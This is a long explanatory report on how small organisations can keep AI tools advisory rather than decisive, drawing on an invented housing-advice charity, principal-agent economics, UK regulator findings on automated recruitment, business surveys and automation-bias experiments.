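# Keeping AI tools advisory in small organisations

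## What does it mean for an AI tool to advise and not decide?

Organisations of every size use artificial intelligence (AI) tools to sort job applications, summarise case files, score funding requests and draft replies to applicants. In an advisory use, the tool prepares material, compares options or recommends one, and a person weighs the case before deciding. In a decisive use, the tool's output settles the outcome, whether or not a person formally approves it. Outsiders often cannot tell which use is involved, because the software and the signature on the letter are the same in both cases.

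The decider should do that weighing. This is the named person who has the authority to make a given decision and answers for it. Someone can have that authority without exercising it. Economists distinguish formal authority, the recognised right to make a decision, from real authority, which is effective control over the outcome and may lie with whoever supplies the information.

Small organisations have particular trouble keeping the two kinds of use apart. A small organisation here means a business, charity, practice or association with fewer than 50 staff, usually without its own legal, personnel or compliance department. Many already rely on AI. UK Fundraising's *Charity Digital Skills Report 2026* (2026), a news summary of the UK charity sector's annual survey, reports that 79% of charities said they routinely use it. The survey drew 807 responses, 71% of them from small charities.

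The example throughout is an invented housing-advice charity with fourteen staff, so nothing that happens in it is evidence. It has a director, a casework manager, an office manager, eight advisers, a fundraiser, a part-time bookkeeper and a receptionist. By habit rather than any written rule, the director hires staff, the casework manager chooses which tenants to represent against their landlords, the office manager handles small hardship grants, and the advisers refer clients for health support. Staff share a subscription to a general chatbot, and the charity's recruitment software recently gained some AI features without the charity requesting them.

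### Five steps towards an outcome

Engineers have long divided decisions into stages to work out which ones a machine should take over. The usual reference is *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* (Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke, 2025) summarises its stages as acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out, each of which a designer can automate to a different degree. For an office, the selection stage needs to be split in two, making five stages in all, because recommending an option is different from choosing it.

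| Step | What the tool does | In the charity's hardship fund |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | Gathers, summarises or drafts | Condenses each application to a few lines |
| Compare | Sets options against criteria | Scores every application against the fund's criteria |
| Recommend | Names a preferred option | Suggests which applicants to pay |
| Decide | Settles the outcome | Fixes who gets a grant and who does not |
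| Act | Sends, pays or rejects | Issues the payments and the refusal emails |

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, make nearly the same distinctions, separating prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. They present these terms as their own working vocabulary, not an established taxonomy, and the five steps are likewise a working aid for identifying a tool's role.

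Suppose twelve tenants apply to the hardship fund in one week and there is money for seven. The office manager pastes the applications and the fund's criteria into the chatbot. It returns a single page with a short summary of each application, a table of scores and a closing sentence suggesting which seven to pay. Everything that follows assumes this same page.

The chatbot's role is advisory whether it prepares, compares or recommends. It prepares if the office manager uses its summaries to navigate the files, then reads the applications and picks seven. It also compares if its scores lead the office manager to recheck two low-ranked applications and find that both tenants simply forgot to attach a rent statement. It recommends if the office manager treats its suggested seven as a proposal, checks it against the files and swaps one name.

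On a bad Friday the office manager copies the seven names straight onto the payment list. The chatbot has then made the decision, because nobody weighed the seven grants or the five refusals, even though a person approved the list and a person's name is on it. In the last step, the charity connects the chatbot to its email and its bank, and the payments and refusals go out automatically. Only this step needs different software, so someone who inspected the chatbot without watching the office manager could not tell the first four situations apart.

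A tool can act without deciding. A payment system that sends £200 after the office manager has weighed the case and approved the sum is carrying out the manager's decision. The danger comes when a tool acts on its own output. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Governance, Responsible Use, and Employment Decision-Making*, a sample policy from the US employers' association AAIM, therefore requires a human to confirm any consequential or irreversible action before an AI system takes it. Regulators are unlikely to accept the system's independence as a defence. In *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*, Stan (2026) quotes Richard Nevinson of the ICO, the UK's data-protection regulator, as saying of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little supervision) that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance."

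The same tool can also advise on some cases and decide others. Suppose the office manager reads the seven suggested applications carefully and never opens the other five. The chatbot has then advised on the seven but decided the outcome for the other five. Ranking and filtering are risky because they look like comparison but settle the matter for anyone below the point where the reader stops. AAIM's policy forbids employers to let AI alone leave an applicant "ranked out of consideration" without meaningful human review. It also gives buyers a good question to ask a supplier, which is whether a feature generates, scores, ranks, filters, recommends or acts.

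Not every automatic refusal is a decision by the tool. The ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), gives the example of a business that decides in advance which payment cards it accepts. The system that rejects a card only applies a rule a human has already made. An online form that turns away tenants from outside the charity's borough does the same. But software that estimates which applicants will spend a grant unwisely produces a judgement about people, and a person needs to make the decision.

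### Real tools at different steps

Preparation is the most common use and the easiest to keep advisory. Six of the people interviewed for *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (2025) used AI for outreach and external communication, and in every case it produced first drafts that staff then adapted. A UK debt-advice charity had AI draft the letters that confirm to clients what their adviser told them. Across two pilots and more than 500 letters, over 45% were ready to send unchanged and a further 47% needed at most two or three minutes of editing, according to Money Advice Trust's *Harnessing AI to transform confirmation of advice letters*. The setting helps, because an adviser who has just held the conversation can check the letter against it. If the tool drafted a letter from a file the adviser had never read, the adviser would have much less to check it against.

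Caddy is an AI assistant built within the Citizens Advice network in England and Wales. When an adviser asks about a client's problem, Caddy searches a short list of trusted sources and drafts an answer, which a supervisor edits, approves or rejects before the adviser uses it with the client. Stanford Law School's *How AI is Augmenting Human-Led Legal Advice at Citizens Advice* reports that in a pilot of four to six weeks in six local offices, response times fell from ten minutes to four and supervisors approved 80% of the answers. Since one answer in five failed review, the supervisors' check was more than a formality.

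Some advisers found the wait for a supervisor tiresome, and the team began to explore letting experienced advisers approve answers themselves. It also hoped to build a bank of vetted answers for use without review, perhaps leading to a chatbot that clients could consult directly on basic questions. Caddy's drafts might be the same in every case, but under self-approval the person who asked the question would also be the only check on the answer. With a client-facing chatbot, no member of staff would see the answer before a tenant acted on it, and the project would have to drop its founding rule that clients must always speak to a human. Each change is a sensible response to people waiting for help, and a tool would probably move from advising to deciding through changes like these. A fourteen-person charity could copy the supervisor's check, but not easily the rest of the project, which drew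 on a network of 270 local organisations.

Holmberg and colleagues argue that this sort of drift is common, and that tools meant to support human decisions often automate them unintentionally. When a system opens with a recommendation, the person starts from that answer and works backwards, and may end up passively supervising the system's analysis. Their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment. They also acknowledge that heavy automation can be acceptable where little is at stake, so an organisation has to know which of its decisions carry high stakes.

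### Which decisions are consequential

A consequential decision is one that materially affects a person's job, money, rights or health. The invented charity makes all four kinds. Leaving a candidate off the shortlist for an adviser's post affects a job, and refusing a hardship grant affects money. Declining to represent a tenant at an eviction hearing affects their ability to defend a legal right, and not referring a distressed client for counselling may affect their health. The wording of the newsletter has no such effect on anyone, so the chatbot can choose it, as long as someone reads the newsletter before it goes out.

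Whether an AI tool advises or decides depends on the context in which it is used. MIT CISR, a management research centre at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, found that the same AI capability can be safe in one context and risky in another. It interviewed executives at nine global companies, but the point largely applies to small offices too. The ICO's *What is ADM?* (2026) gives two contrasting examples. Using AI to summarise a meeting is in most cases unlikely to have a significant effect on anyone, whereas a hospital system that sorts incoming patients by urgency clearly does. A disciplinary hearing could be an exception, because the summary may be all that the director reads before deciding whether to dismiss someone.

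The size of the sum is not a reliable guide either. A £40 grant is a small expense for the charity but may be a week's heating for the person who asked for it. According to the ICO's draft, a decision with little impact on most people can weigh heavily on someone already at risk, and most of a housing charity's clients are at risk in some way. Besides job, money, rights and health, the regulator's checklist of significant effects includes education, housing, access to essential services, reputation, behaviour and personal choices. Much of that affects a person through the first four anyway, but the list is worth reading when a case seems to fit none of them. In November 2026 the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still listed the regulator's guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming, so the checklist remains provisional. UK law has a separate test, meaningful human involvement, for whether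 a person took enough part in a decision.

Shift scheduling is a borderline case. If software swaps two salaried advisers' Tuesdays on the advice line with three weeks' notice, the change has very little effect. The ICO, by contrast, describes a factory where an algorithm predicts each worker's productivity and sets the rate of pay for every shift, and treats that as a significant decision. Most rotas lie somewhere between. The Shift Project's *Consequences of Routine Work Schedule Instability for Worker Health and Wellbeing*, a study of US service workers, reports psychological distress among 64% of those who had had a shift cancelled, against less than half of those who had not. Workers with under a week's notice of their schedules were also more distressed than those with two weeks or more. These are associations, and employers who cancel shifts may be bad employers in other ways too.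 Large shops and restaurant chains also differ greatly from an advice charity. The findings are still reason enough to judge each rota change by its effects.

The charity could let software arrange the rota as long as hours, pay and reasonable notice stayed the same. A change that cuts the receptionist's paid hours, cancels a shift at short notice or conflicts with someone's medical treatment would go to a decider. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone if they cannot confidently tell whom a decision will hurt. A small organisation can keep a decision register, a short written list of its consequential decisions and who takes each.

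### What sets a small organisation apart

Large companies commission AI systems for particular decisions, while small ones mostly use general chatbots or the AI built into software they already pay for. The OECD's *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (2026), a survey of more than 2,000 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries, found that most were using off-the-shelf products, while some were experimenting with agents. Of the firms that used AI, 76% relied on simple tools for isolated uses, according to Entnerd's *OECD Study*. The sample was not representative, and medium-sized firms can be several times larger than the organisations this report calls small.

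A standalone chatbot happens to make oversight easier, because nothing happens until a person takes its output somewhere else, and that person always has a chance to stop and think. AI features built into other software remove that chance. AAIM warns in its policy that suppliers frequently switch these features on by default, and that they can operate without anyone having chosen to adopt them. The charity's director might open the recruitment software and start with the names at the top, not realising that since the last update the list has been ordered by score instead of application date.

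A particular drawback of chatbots is that colleagues cannot see them in use. Charity Excellence's *AI Future Charity Report Part 1* (2026), citing the previous year's sector survey, describes most AI use in UK charities as informal and ungoverned, often by individuals acting alone. Only 2% of charities reported using AI at a strategic level. Official figures will miss much of this. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft impact assessment, says 1% of small businesses reported automated decision-making in 2024, compared with 10% of large ones. It adds that many organisations classify their systems as "decision support", and infers that people remain involved in them. That may be right, but the classification is weak evidence for it, since what happened on the office manager's bad Friday would also have been classified as decision support.

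In a small organisation one person holds several roles, which mostly hinders oversight. At the charity, the office manager writes the fund's criteria, runs the chatbot, approves the list and makes the payments. A larger body would spread those jobs over three or four people, any of whom might ask why a family with a newborn was ranked eleventh. The charity's size partly makes up for this, because the office manager can walk across the room and ask the adviser who met the family.

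Unwritten rules make oversight harder. The office manager may know that the charity never refuses a family with a baby in winter, but if nobody has written that down, the chatbot will score applications against criteria the charity does not really use, and the scores will look just as exact. It is also hard to say who may overrule the tool when nobody has said who decides. Only 36% of small charities have an AI policy, according to UK Fundraising. Charity Times' *‘Squeezed organisational finances’ biggest barrier to charities’ digital progress* gives a similar figure for small charities that either have a policy or are developing one, compared with almost four in five large charities. Informality does at least make the problem quick to fix, since fourteen people can agree on a new rule in an afternoon.

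Lacking a specialist has no such upside. Atkinson (2021), in *Small firms, owner managers and strategic human resource management*, describes small firms as dominated by their owner-managers and lacking in-house personnel specialists. Technology tends to fall to whoever is nearby. *Building and Governing AI Systems* (2026), a paper on social workers and AI, calls this person the "accidental techie". At the charity, this is the receptionist, who once fixed the printer and now looks after the recruitment software's settings but has no say over recruitment. AAIM's drafting notes call unowned responsibilities "the most common failure point". They offer no data for that, but the remedy they suggest is simple. They consider one named owner enough where staff use only standalone tools, by hand.

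A small organisation's greatest advantage in keeping an AI tool advisory is that its staff know the people affected. An adviser who has visited a client at home will notice when a summary leaves out the damp or the disabled son. This claim is based on how small organisations work, because the surveys cover tools and policies, not individual decisions. The advantage is weaker with job applicants and first-time clients, who are usually strangers, and the chatbot's summary may be all that anyone knows about them. Familiarity can also tempt the person deciding to blame the tool, because telling a client face to face that the system scored them below the threshold is easier than saying "I turned you down". Someone who does this has little reason to reopen the file.

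## How does a recommendation become the decision, and how often?

A person who approves a recommendation without knowing the case has no grounds for choosing anything else. The economists Aghion and Tirole (1997) studied this problem in companies. Their paper, *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, examines when a subordinate who may only recommend ends up controlling the decision. They argue that this depends on who has the relevant information, and that even a sensible, well-meaning boss will often accept the subordinate's recommendation.

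### Who knows enough to choose

Suppose the charity can represent one more tenant in court next week, and several tenants want the slot. The casework manager has the formal authority to choose, and an adviser recommends. The cases look alike at first, so the manager and the adviser each investigate them separately. Each learns either everything that matters or nothing. The manager learns everything with probability E, and the adviser with probability e. Raising either probability takes effort, and raising it all the way to 1 is never worth the effort.

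An informed manager takes their own first choice, whatever the adviser proposed. If only the adviser is informed, the manager follows the recommendation, and the adviser has real authority. This happens with probability (1 − E)e, where E is the probability that the manager is informed and e is the probability that the adviser is. If neither is informed, nobody gets the slot, because Aghion and Tirole assume that some choices are so bad that picking blindly is worse than picking no one.

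| What happens | E = 0.1, e = 0.9 | E = 0.6, e = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| The manager's own choice goes ahead: E | 10% | 60% |
| The adviser's choice goes ahead: (1 − E)e | 81% | 36% |
| Nothing goes ahead: (1 − E)(1 − e) | 9% | 4% |

The manager has the same formal authority in both columns, which differ only in how often the manager finds out enough to use it.

Following advice blindly is reasonable in Aghion and Tirole's model because the manager's and adviser's interests partly agree. If the manager's own first choice is worth B to the manager, the adviser's first choice is worth αB to the manager on average, where α is above 0 and at most 1. The manager can then expect EB + (1 − E)eαB, minus the effort of finding out, where E and e are the probabilities that the manager and the adviser, respectively, learn what the options are worth. Since α is above zero, an uninformed manager does better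 by approving the adviser's proposal than by blocking it. Aghion and Tirole call this approval rubber-stamping.

How much the manager loses by checking less depends on α. If B is 100, e is 0.9 and α is 0.9, raising E from 0.1 to 0.6 increases the manager's result from 82.9 to 92.4, before subtracting the effort of checking. If α is only 0.3, the same extra checking increases it from 34.3 to 70.8, almost four times the gain. Checking helps most when the adviser wants something different from the manager. It helps less as the adviser becomes better informed, so a manager will tend to check least closely the advisers who most often have an answer.

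The model simplifies a good deal by assuming that people learn everything or nothing, that pay does not influence what the adviser recommends, and that an adviser who knows nothing admits it. The paper is also theoretical. Aghion and Tirole illustrate it with companies such as General Motors and Du Pont, but concede that systematic evidence on real authority is hard to find. Still, the argument requires only one person who decides and one who advises, so it applies to an office of fourteen as well as to a carmaker.

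In Aghion and Tirole's main model, an uninformed superior approves everything only because the model assumes that the adviser's preferred option never harms the superior. In a footnote, they consider a case where one of the options would be harmful. The superior can then withhold approval until the adviser produces evidence that rules the harmful option out. A tenant who is wrongly refused representation can lose their home, so the position of the charity's casework manager is closer to the footnote's case than to the main model.

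### When the adviser is an AI tool

Unlike the adviser, a chatbot asked to rank six tenants will usually rank them even if the files lack the information it needs. If it always names someone, and the manager cannot tell an informed answer from an empty one, its choice goes ahead whenever the manager is uninformed. The probability of this is 1 − E, which is 90% in the first column of the table and 40% in the second. In the cases where nothing happened with the adviser, a recommendation with no basis now goes through.

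The reasons for leaving an adviser alone are also weaker when the adviser is a chatbot. In the model, an adviser who expects to be overruled puts less work into gathering information. Aghion and Tirole conclude that a firm does best when its boss is somewhat overloaded, because subordinates have more reason to show initiative when the boss has no time to interfere. A chatbot doesn't put in less effort because someone reads the files, so the charity gains only time by not checking it.

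The chatbot has no interests in the sense the model requires, such as a career to advance or favourite clients. But α can still represent how good the chatbot's choice is by the charity's own standards. The quality of that choice depends on the criteria the manager typed in, what the files contain and how the supplier built the product. The manager may have learned over several years how far to trust a particular adviser, but a software update can change α overnight without anyone at the charity noticing.

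Aghion and Tirole also distinguish hard information, which the other person can verify without effort, from soft information, which amounts to a suggestion. A sentence copied from the tenant's letter, with its page number, is fairly hard. A chatbot's score of 62 is soft, however exact it looks, because the manager can't tell from the number whether it is right.

In the model, an informed superior always acts on what they know. This is probably too optimistic, because someone may read the whole file and still defer to the tool, a tendency known as automation bias. E is therefore best read as an upper limit on how often the person is in control.

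### Where control slips

E varies from case to case, even for the same decider. The way a tool presents its output can reduce E almost to zero in some cases while leaving it high in others.

Ranking, as with the hardship fund, reduces E to zero for everyone below the point where the reader stops. Filtering goes further, because a ranked list still shows the names at the bottom, while a screen that says "12 matching candidates" doesn't show who failed to match. The ICO's *Key findings* on automated recruitment reports that employers mostly used these tools early, before applicants had any direct contact with a person. Someone screened out at that point has had no chance to impress anyone in another way.

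Defaults influence decisions by making it easier to agree than to disagree. If a hardship-fund form reaches the office manager with "refuse" already ticked and a reason filled in, agreeing takes one click, but disagreeing means opening the file, changing the answer and writing a new reason. In Aghion and Tirole's model, nothing happens when nobody knows enough, but here the applicant gets a refusal. If the software also sends out any refusal left untouched for a week, it can turn someone down while the office manager is on holiday.

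A summary can be harder to guard against because the reader feels informed. Suppose a tenant's three-page statement becomes "single man, 34, in work, two months' arrears", leaving out that the landlord served notice the day after the tenant complained about the boiler. The casework manager might read every summary carefully and honestly say that every tenant got proper consideration. But the manager would not know about the timing of the notice, which might have won this tenant the slot, and rereading the summary would not reveal it.

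Time pressure can also turn a recommendation into the decision. Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which the superior starts investigating only after the proposal arrives, and each day of delay costs money. The more urgent the matter, the shorter the investigation, and a superior who trusts the adviser enough approves the proposal without investigating. They mention company directors and outside thesis examiners, who usually have to accept the finished document if they waited for it before getting involved. An office manager who first sees the hardship applications as a ranked page on Friday afternoon, with payments due at five, is in a similar position.

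Overload has a similar effect even without a deadline. A superior with many subordinates can give each only limited attention, and ends up endorsing proposals that a closer look would have stopped. AI tools make this worse because they speed up writing recommendations far more than reading files. When an adviser took an hour to write up a case, that also limited how many write-ups a manager could receive in a day.

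### What the UK regulator found in recruitment

The best evidence that recommendations become decisions in real organisations comes from hiring. The ICO gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. In *Recruitment rewired* (March 2026), it concluded that many employers that automate recruitment are likely relying on decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

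Most of the employers, however, believed they were using the tools for decision support, according to the *Meaningful human involvement* chapter of the ICO's report. Their belief had some basis. The tools scored each candidate for suitability or "fit", and the employers required hiring managers to review the scores, usually on a dashboard, and to select by hand who went through to the next stage.

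The regulator frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates. Employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on scores when there were many applications. A manager could therefore consider one candidate while another, who had applied for the same job through the same system, was rejected based on a low score.

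In one of the report's case studies, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green, and the manager can open everyone's answers. The manager has been trained to review all the scores, but concentrates on the greens, looks at some of the ambers and only glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO counts the red rejections as solely automated decisions, despite the training and the glance. In another example, a recruiter goes through every candidate's score, profile and answers, has CVs and other material to hand, and then decides. The ICO accepts this as meaningful human involvement, even though the software ranks the candidates in much the same way.

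Some employers' own specialists had helped design the scoring. The ICO did not think this was enough, because the design work happens before anyone applies and cannot change the outcome for a particular applicant. The same reasoning would apply to a charity whose office manager carefully wrote the fund's criteria and then copied the chatbot's list.

The employers volunteered, and the ICO describes the exercise as neither an audit nor an investigation. Its report names no employers or tools and gives no percentage for how many fell short, and the ICO did not examine what happened to the candidates. Employers willing to discuss their hiring with a regulator may well be more careful than average, which would mean that practice is worse among employers generally, but nobody has checked whether this is so.

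The scale is also far from that of a small organisation. The regulator planned to scrutinise major employers, and one of its examples is a company with around 10,000 applications for 100 roles. A charity with fourteen staff has far fewer applications but also no recruitment team, and whether a file gets read depends on the number of files per reader.

### One vacancy at the charity

Suppose 120 people apply to the invented charity for an adviser's post. The recruitment software marks 12 of them green, 28 amber and 80 red. The director reads the 40 green and amber applications properly, turns down 34 and invites six people to interview. The director then rejects all 80 red applications at once, although nobody has opened them.

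The director decided 40 of the 120 outcomes and the software decided the other 80. In the model's terms, E was 1 for the first group and 0 for the second, so it averaged one third. Because the software gives everyone a colour, it settled the remaining two thirds. It made 80 of the 114 rejections, or 70%. Yet the director chose all six people who came to interview, and would be sincere in saying "I decide who we see".

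At five minutes a file, the 80 red applications would have taken six hours and forty minutes to review, most of a working day for someone who also runs the charity. Saving that time is presumably why the software has colours, and the ICO acknowledges that employers buy these tools to reduce human work.

If one in twenty of the applicants marked red would have earned an interview on a proper reading, the charity has lost four good candidates, and the director will never find out. When the software marks a weak candidate green, the candidate interviews badly and the director becomes a little more sceptical of the software. But the director never meets the applicants marked red, and so could grow more confident in the software while it goes on marking strong candidates red.

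The count would change if some of the rejections followed from a fixed rule. Employers told the ICO about "kill questions", yes-or-no questions at the start of a form, such as whether the applicant has the right to work in the UK. The ICO does not consider the result a decision, any more than the refusal of a payment card. If 30 of the 80 applicants rated red had answered no to the right-to-work question, the software would have decided 50 of the remaining 90 cases, which is still more than half.

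### How often AI tools decide

Nobody has counted what share of consequential decisions AI tools settle in small organisations. The closest evidence is a few surveys in which firms or managers describe their own habits. The *UK Business Data Survey 2026* (2026), from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), covered 4,450 businesses between October 2025 and January 2026. The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports a European Commission poll of small, medium and somewhat larger companies, with results from October 2026. Resume Builder, a résumé company, commissioned an online poll of 1,342 US managers in June 2025. The ICO cites a poll by Zinc, a background-checking firm, of 1,000 UK personnel and recruitment professionals.

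| Source | Whose answers | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Brussels Times | Small to mid-sized EU companies | Fully automating decisions | 2% |
| DSIT | UK firms that handle digital data and use AI | Using tools that decide without human involvement | 5% |
| Resume Builder | US managers who use AI to manage staff | Letting AI decide without human input "often" or "all the time" | 21% |
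| ICO, citing Zinc | UK personnel and recruitment professionals | Automating rejections entirely | 37% |

These figures measure different things, so averaging them would be a mistake. The DSIT figure is the best starting point for a small UK organisation because it is broken down by size, although the rate varies little. Among firms that use AI, 5% of sole traders reported automated decision-making, compared with 8% of large firms. AI use varies much more, from 40% of sole traders and 41% of firms with up to nine employees to 51% of those with 10 to 49 and 82% of large firms. Since 41% of all firms that handle digital data use AI, the 5% works out at about 2% of data-handling firms.

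The older figures of 1% for small firms and 10% for large ones aren't directly comparable with the new ones, because DSIT changed the wording of the questions and which firms were asked them. In the earlier survey it asked every firm that handled digital data about automated decisions, and in the new one it asked only those that use AI. The new figures also have weaknesses. The adjusted response rate was 7.3%, and one senior person answered for each business, according to DSIT's technical report. Only 136 of the interviews were with large firms, so the gap between 5% and 8% could easily be due to chance.

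Resume Builder's widely noted 21% combines the 5% of managers who said "all the time" and the 16% who said "often". Another 24% said "sometimes". These percentages cover only managers who already use AI to manage people, about 61% of those polled, so the 21% is roughly 13% of all the managers. Most of the AI-using managers also said they use it to determine raises (78%), promotions (77%) and dismissals (64%), but it is unclear what they meant by "determine". Axios' *Managers let AI assess raises, promotions, even layoffs, survey finds* points out that they might have been organising material for a performance review or asking ChatGPT whom to lay off.

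The sample is a poor match for a small charity as well. Resume Builder required respondents to have a household income of at least $75,000, at least a two-year college degree and a workplace with more than 11 employees, and it gives no results by size of firm. The company also benefits from alarming headlines about work. Nearly all the managers said they would step in if they disagreed with the AI, but a manager who has not looked at the case has no basis for disagreeing.

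Zinc's 37% may be too high for a different reason. Someone whose form automatically turns away applicants without the right to work could reasonably answer that they automate rejections, but the ICO would not count that as a decision.

Broader questions produce much larger numbers. In *1 in 4 European workplaces make decisions with algorithms and AI*, Desmarais (2025) reports that figure for decisions affecting employees' working lives. Making a decision "with" these tools can include consulting a score and ignoring it. In an OECD survey of more than 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries, 90% of firms in the United States and an average of 79% in four European countries used "algorithmic management". The definition includes software that only allocates shifts or records working time, with or without AI, and the figures do not show who makes the decisions.

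Newer figures for the smallest firms measure how many use AI, not how many let it make decisions. The Office for National Statistics' *Artificial intelligence in UK businesses* (2026) reports that 28% of businesses with fewer than ten employees used at least one AI technology in June 2026, against 49% of those with 250 or more. Among firms using AI, 17% of the smallest and 9% of the largest said they used it extensively. ISER's *Major jump in tech adoption* reports a 2026 British Chambers of Commerce survey in which 54% of UK firms were using AI. Estimates of AI use differ by more than twenty percentage points, so any figure for how many firms let AI decide deserves little weight.

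### Reported checking

For DSIT's *AI Adoption Research*, interviewers spoke to 3,500 private businesses in early 2025, of which 700 used AI. Of those 700, 67% reported significant human input or checking of AI outputs, 17% reported some, 10% "a little" and 2% none. Among both firms with five to nine staff and large firms, 87% reported at least some checking.

Some of that may be good news for small organisations, but the question covered every kind of output. Marketing and administration were the most common areas for AI, each named by 72% of firms that used it or planned to, while 26% named personnel work. One firm described its checking as having the person who generated a blog post proofread it. Proofreading catches errors in the text on the page, but it would not catch the missing fact in the tenant's summary, let alone reveal anything about the 80 people whose applications nobody opened.

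In follow-up interviews, firms mostly said that checking was up to whoever had used the tool, and only a few had a set procedure. DSIT interviewed the person responsible for technology and warns that the survey does not capture AI use that firms do not know about. The survey also left out firms with fewer than five staff and did not target education, health or social work, so it largely missed organisations like the charity.

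### Why "decision support" lowers the count

The low figures all depend on how organisations describe themselves. DSIT defined automated decision-making as tools or systems that decide "automatically without human involvement". The charity's director could truthfully say that none was used for the adviser vacancy, because the director read 40 applications, chose six people and personally clicked "reject" for the others. Although its software had settled two thirds of the outcomes, the charity would be counted as an organisation in which people decide, as would any other charity that hired in the same way.

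A yes-or-no answer for a whole organisation also hides how the work divides. A person may decide the cases marked green while the software decides those marked red, or the office manager may read the files in a quiet week but not in a busy one. The senior person who answers on the firm's behalf also usually knows the procedure better than what colleagues do in practice.

Employers don't know about some of the AI use in their own organisations. The ONS found that 55% of workers reported using AI for work or education, while 35% of businesses with ten or more employees reported using it. The two figures are not strictly comparable, since the first includes study and self-employment, but the ONS suggests that part of the gap may come from employees using AI tools independently. For example, an office manager might paste hardship applications into a chatbot without the director's knowledge, so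 the director would not report it in a survey.

The recruitment findings also undercut the ICO's inference that people remain involved in systems labelled "decision support". Most of the employers it spoke to used that label for tools that, on the evidence it saw, were making the decisions. These findings cannot be used to correct the 2% and 5%, because 30-odd volunteers cannot show how often the label is wrong across the economy. But those figures are better read as the share of firms that know they automate decisions and say so.

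An organisation that wants to know how often its tool's recommendations become decisions has to look at cases. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule their subordinates, with an allowance for subordinates who withhold proposals they expect to fail. A chatbot doesn't withhold proposals for that reason, so the count is simpler, but a total of zero could still mean either that its advice was excellent or that nobody read the files. Counting the files someone opened before the decision went out is more informative. For the charity's vacancy, someone opened 40 of the 120 files.

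## Why do people accept AI recommendations they should reject?

A person can check every answer an AI tool gives without increasing the number of correct decisions. Suppose the charity's chatbot sorts 100 hardship applications into "pay" and "refuse" and gets 90 of them right. The office manager reviews all 100 and corrects two of the ten errors, but also overrules two answers that were right. Eight of the chatbot's errors remain and the manager has added two, so the charity makes ten wrong decisions, as many as it would have made without the review.

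The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic applies to any review. The manager did better than guessing, overruling 20% of the wrong answers and only about 2% of the right ones. But because right answers outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, the review reduces errors only if the manager is more than nine times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. The reviewer has to be more discerning when the tool is more accurate. If the chatbot got 99 in 100 right, the manager would have to be more than 99 times as likely to overrule a wrong answer as a right one. Anyone who later checked the charity's records would see only a conscientious manager who read every file and disagreed with the chatbot four times.

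### Acting on bad advice and missing what the tool left out

Most research concerns the errors that reviewers let through, and automation bias is the usual explanation for them. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) distinguish two kinds of error: commission errors, where people act on wrong advice without examining it critically, and omission errors, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it.

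At the charity, a commission error might start with the chatbot recommending that the fund refuse a tenant whose savings are over the limit. The office manager agrees, although a bank statement in the file shows that the tenant has since spent the money on a funeral. An omission error might start with an adviser asking the chatbot to list the urgent points in a client's letter. The list leaves out a court date on page three, and the adviser doesn't look for deadlines in the letter because the list shows none.

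Much less is known about omission errors with AI. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI risks that drew on more than 100 experts, traces the evidence on both omission and commission errors to research on older automation in aviation and monitoring tasks. Recent experiments with AI mostly give people an answer to accept or reject, so they test for commission errors. In an advice charity, a summary that leaves out a court date is at least as likely to be a problem as a wrong answer.

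Professionals make commission errors too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the scans correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. Correct suggestions improved accuracy, which accounts for part of each gap.

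Rosbach and colleagues found a much lower rate among 28 trained pathology experts. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates on the screen. In about 7% of the assessments, an expert who had been right without the AI changed to a wrong answer after seeing wrong advice. The gap between the two results is smaller than it looks, because the 7% is a share of all the assessments, including those where the AI was right, while the radiologists' figures cover only the scans with wrong suggestions. The AI also improved the pathologists' performance overall, so an organisation can gain from a tool on average even while its staff make some mistakes they would otherwise have avoided.

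### When disagreeing takes more work

The largest of the recent experiments tested whether people let errors pass because correcting them is a nuisance. For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 online participants in the United States ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure attributed to an AI, and participants had to say whether it was correct. The researchers had planted the errors. Half the participants, chosen at random, also had to type in the right figure whenever they called one wrong, while the rest only had to click "incorrect".

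Participants who had to supply the right figure when they disagreed with the AI made fewer corrections and missed more errors. Bengio and colleagues fairly cite this as evidence of automation bias, but their summary leaves out that the same participants also wrongly changed fewer of the AI's correct figures. Their accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% against 66%, but the difference disappeared once Beck and colleagues allowed for other factors such as age and time spent. The extra work made people less willing to correct the AI, whether it was right or wrong.

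How many errors people caught depended heavily on what they knew. They caught 82% of misspelt or invented numbers and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category, which anyone can find by looking at the table again. They caught only 31% of the mistakes that required an understanding of the reporting rules. Some of those misses had little to do with trusting an AI. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it cannot show how many errors people would have made unaided.

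### How much evidence a person demands

Signal detection theory can describe a change like this, where the mix of mistakes changes but the total does not. It separates two qualities of a person's judgement. Sensitivity is how well they tell one kind of case from another, such as applicants who qualify for a grant from those who don't. The criterion is how much evidence they require before giving a particular answer, such as "refuse".

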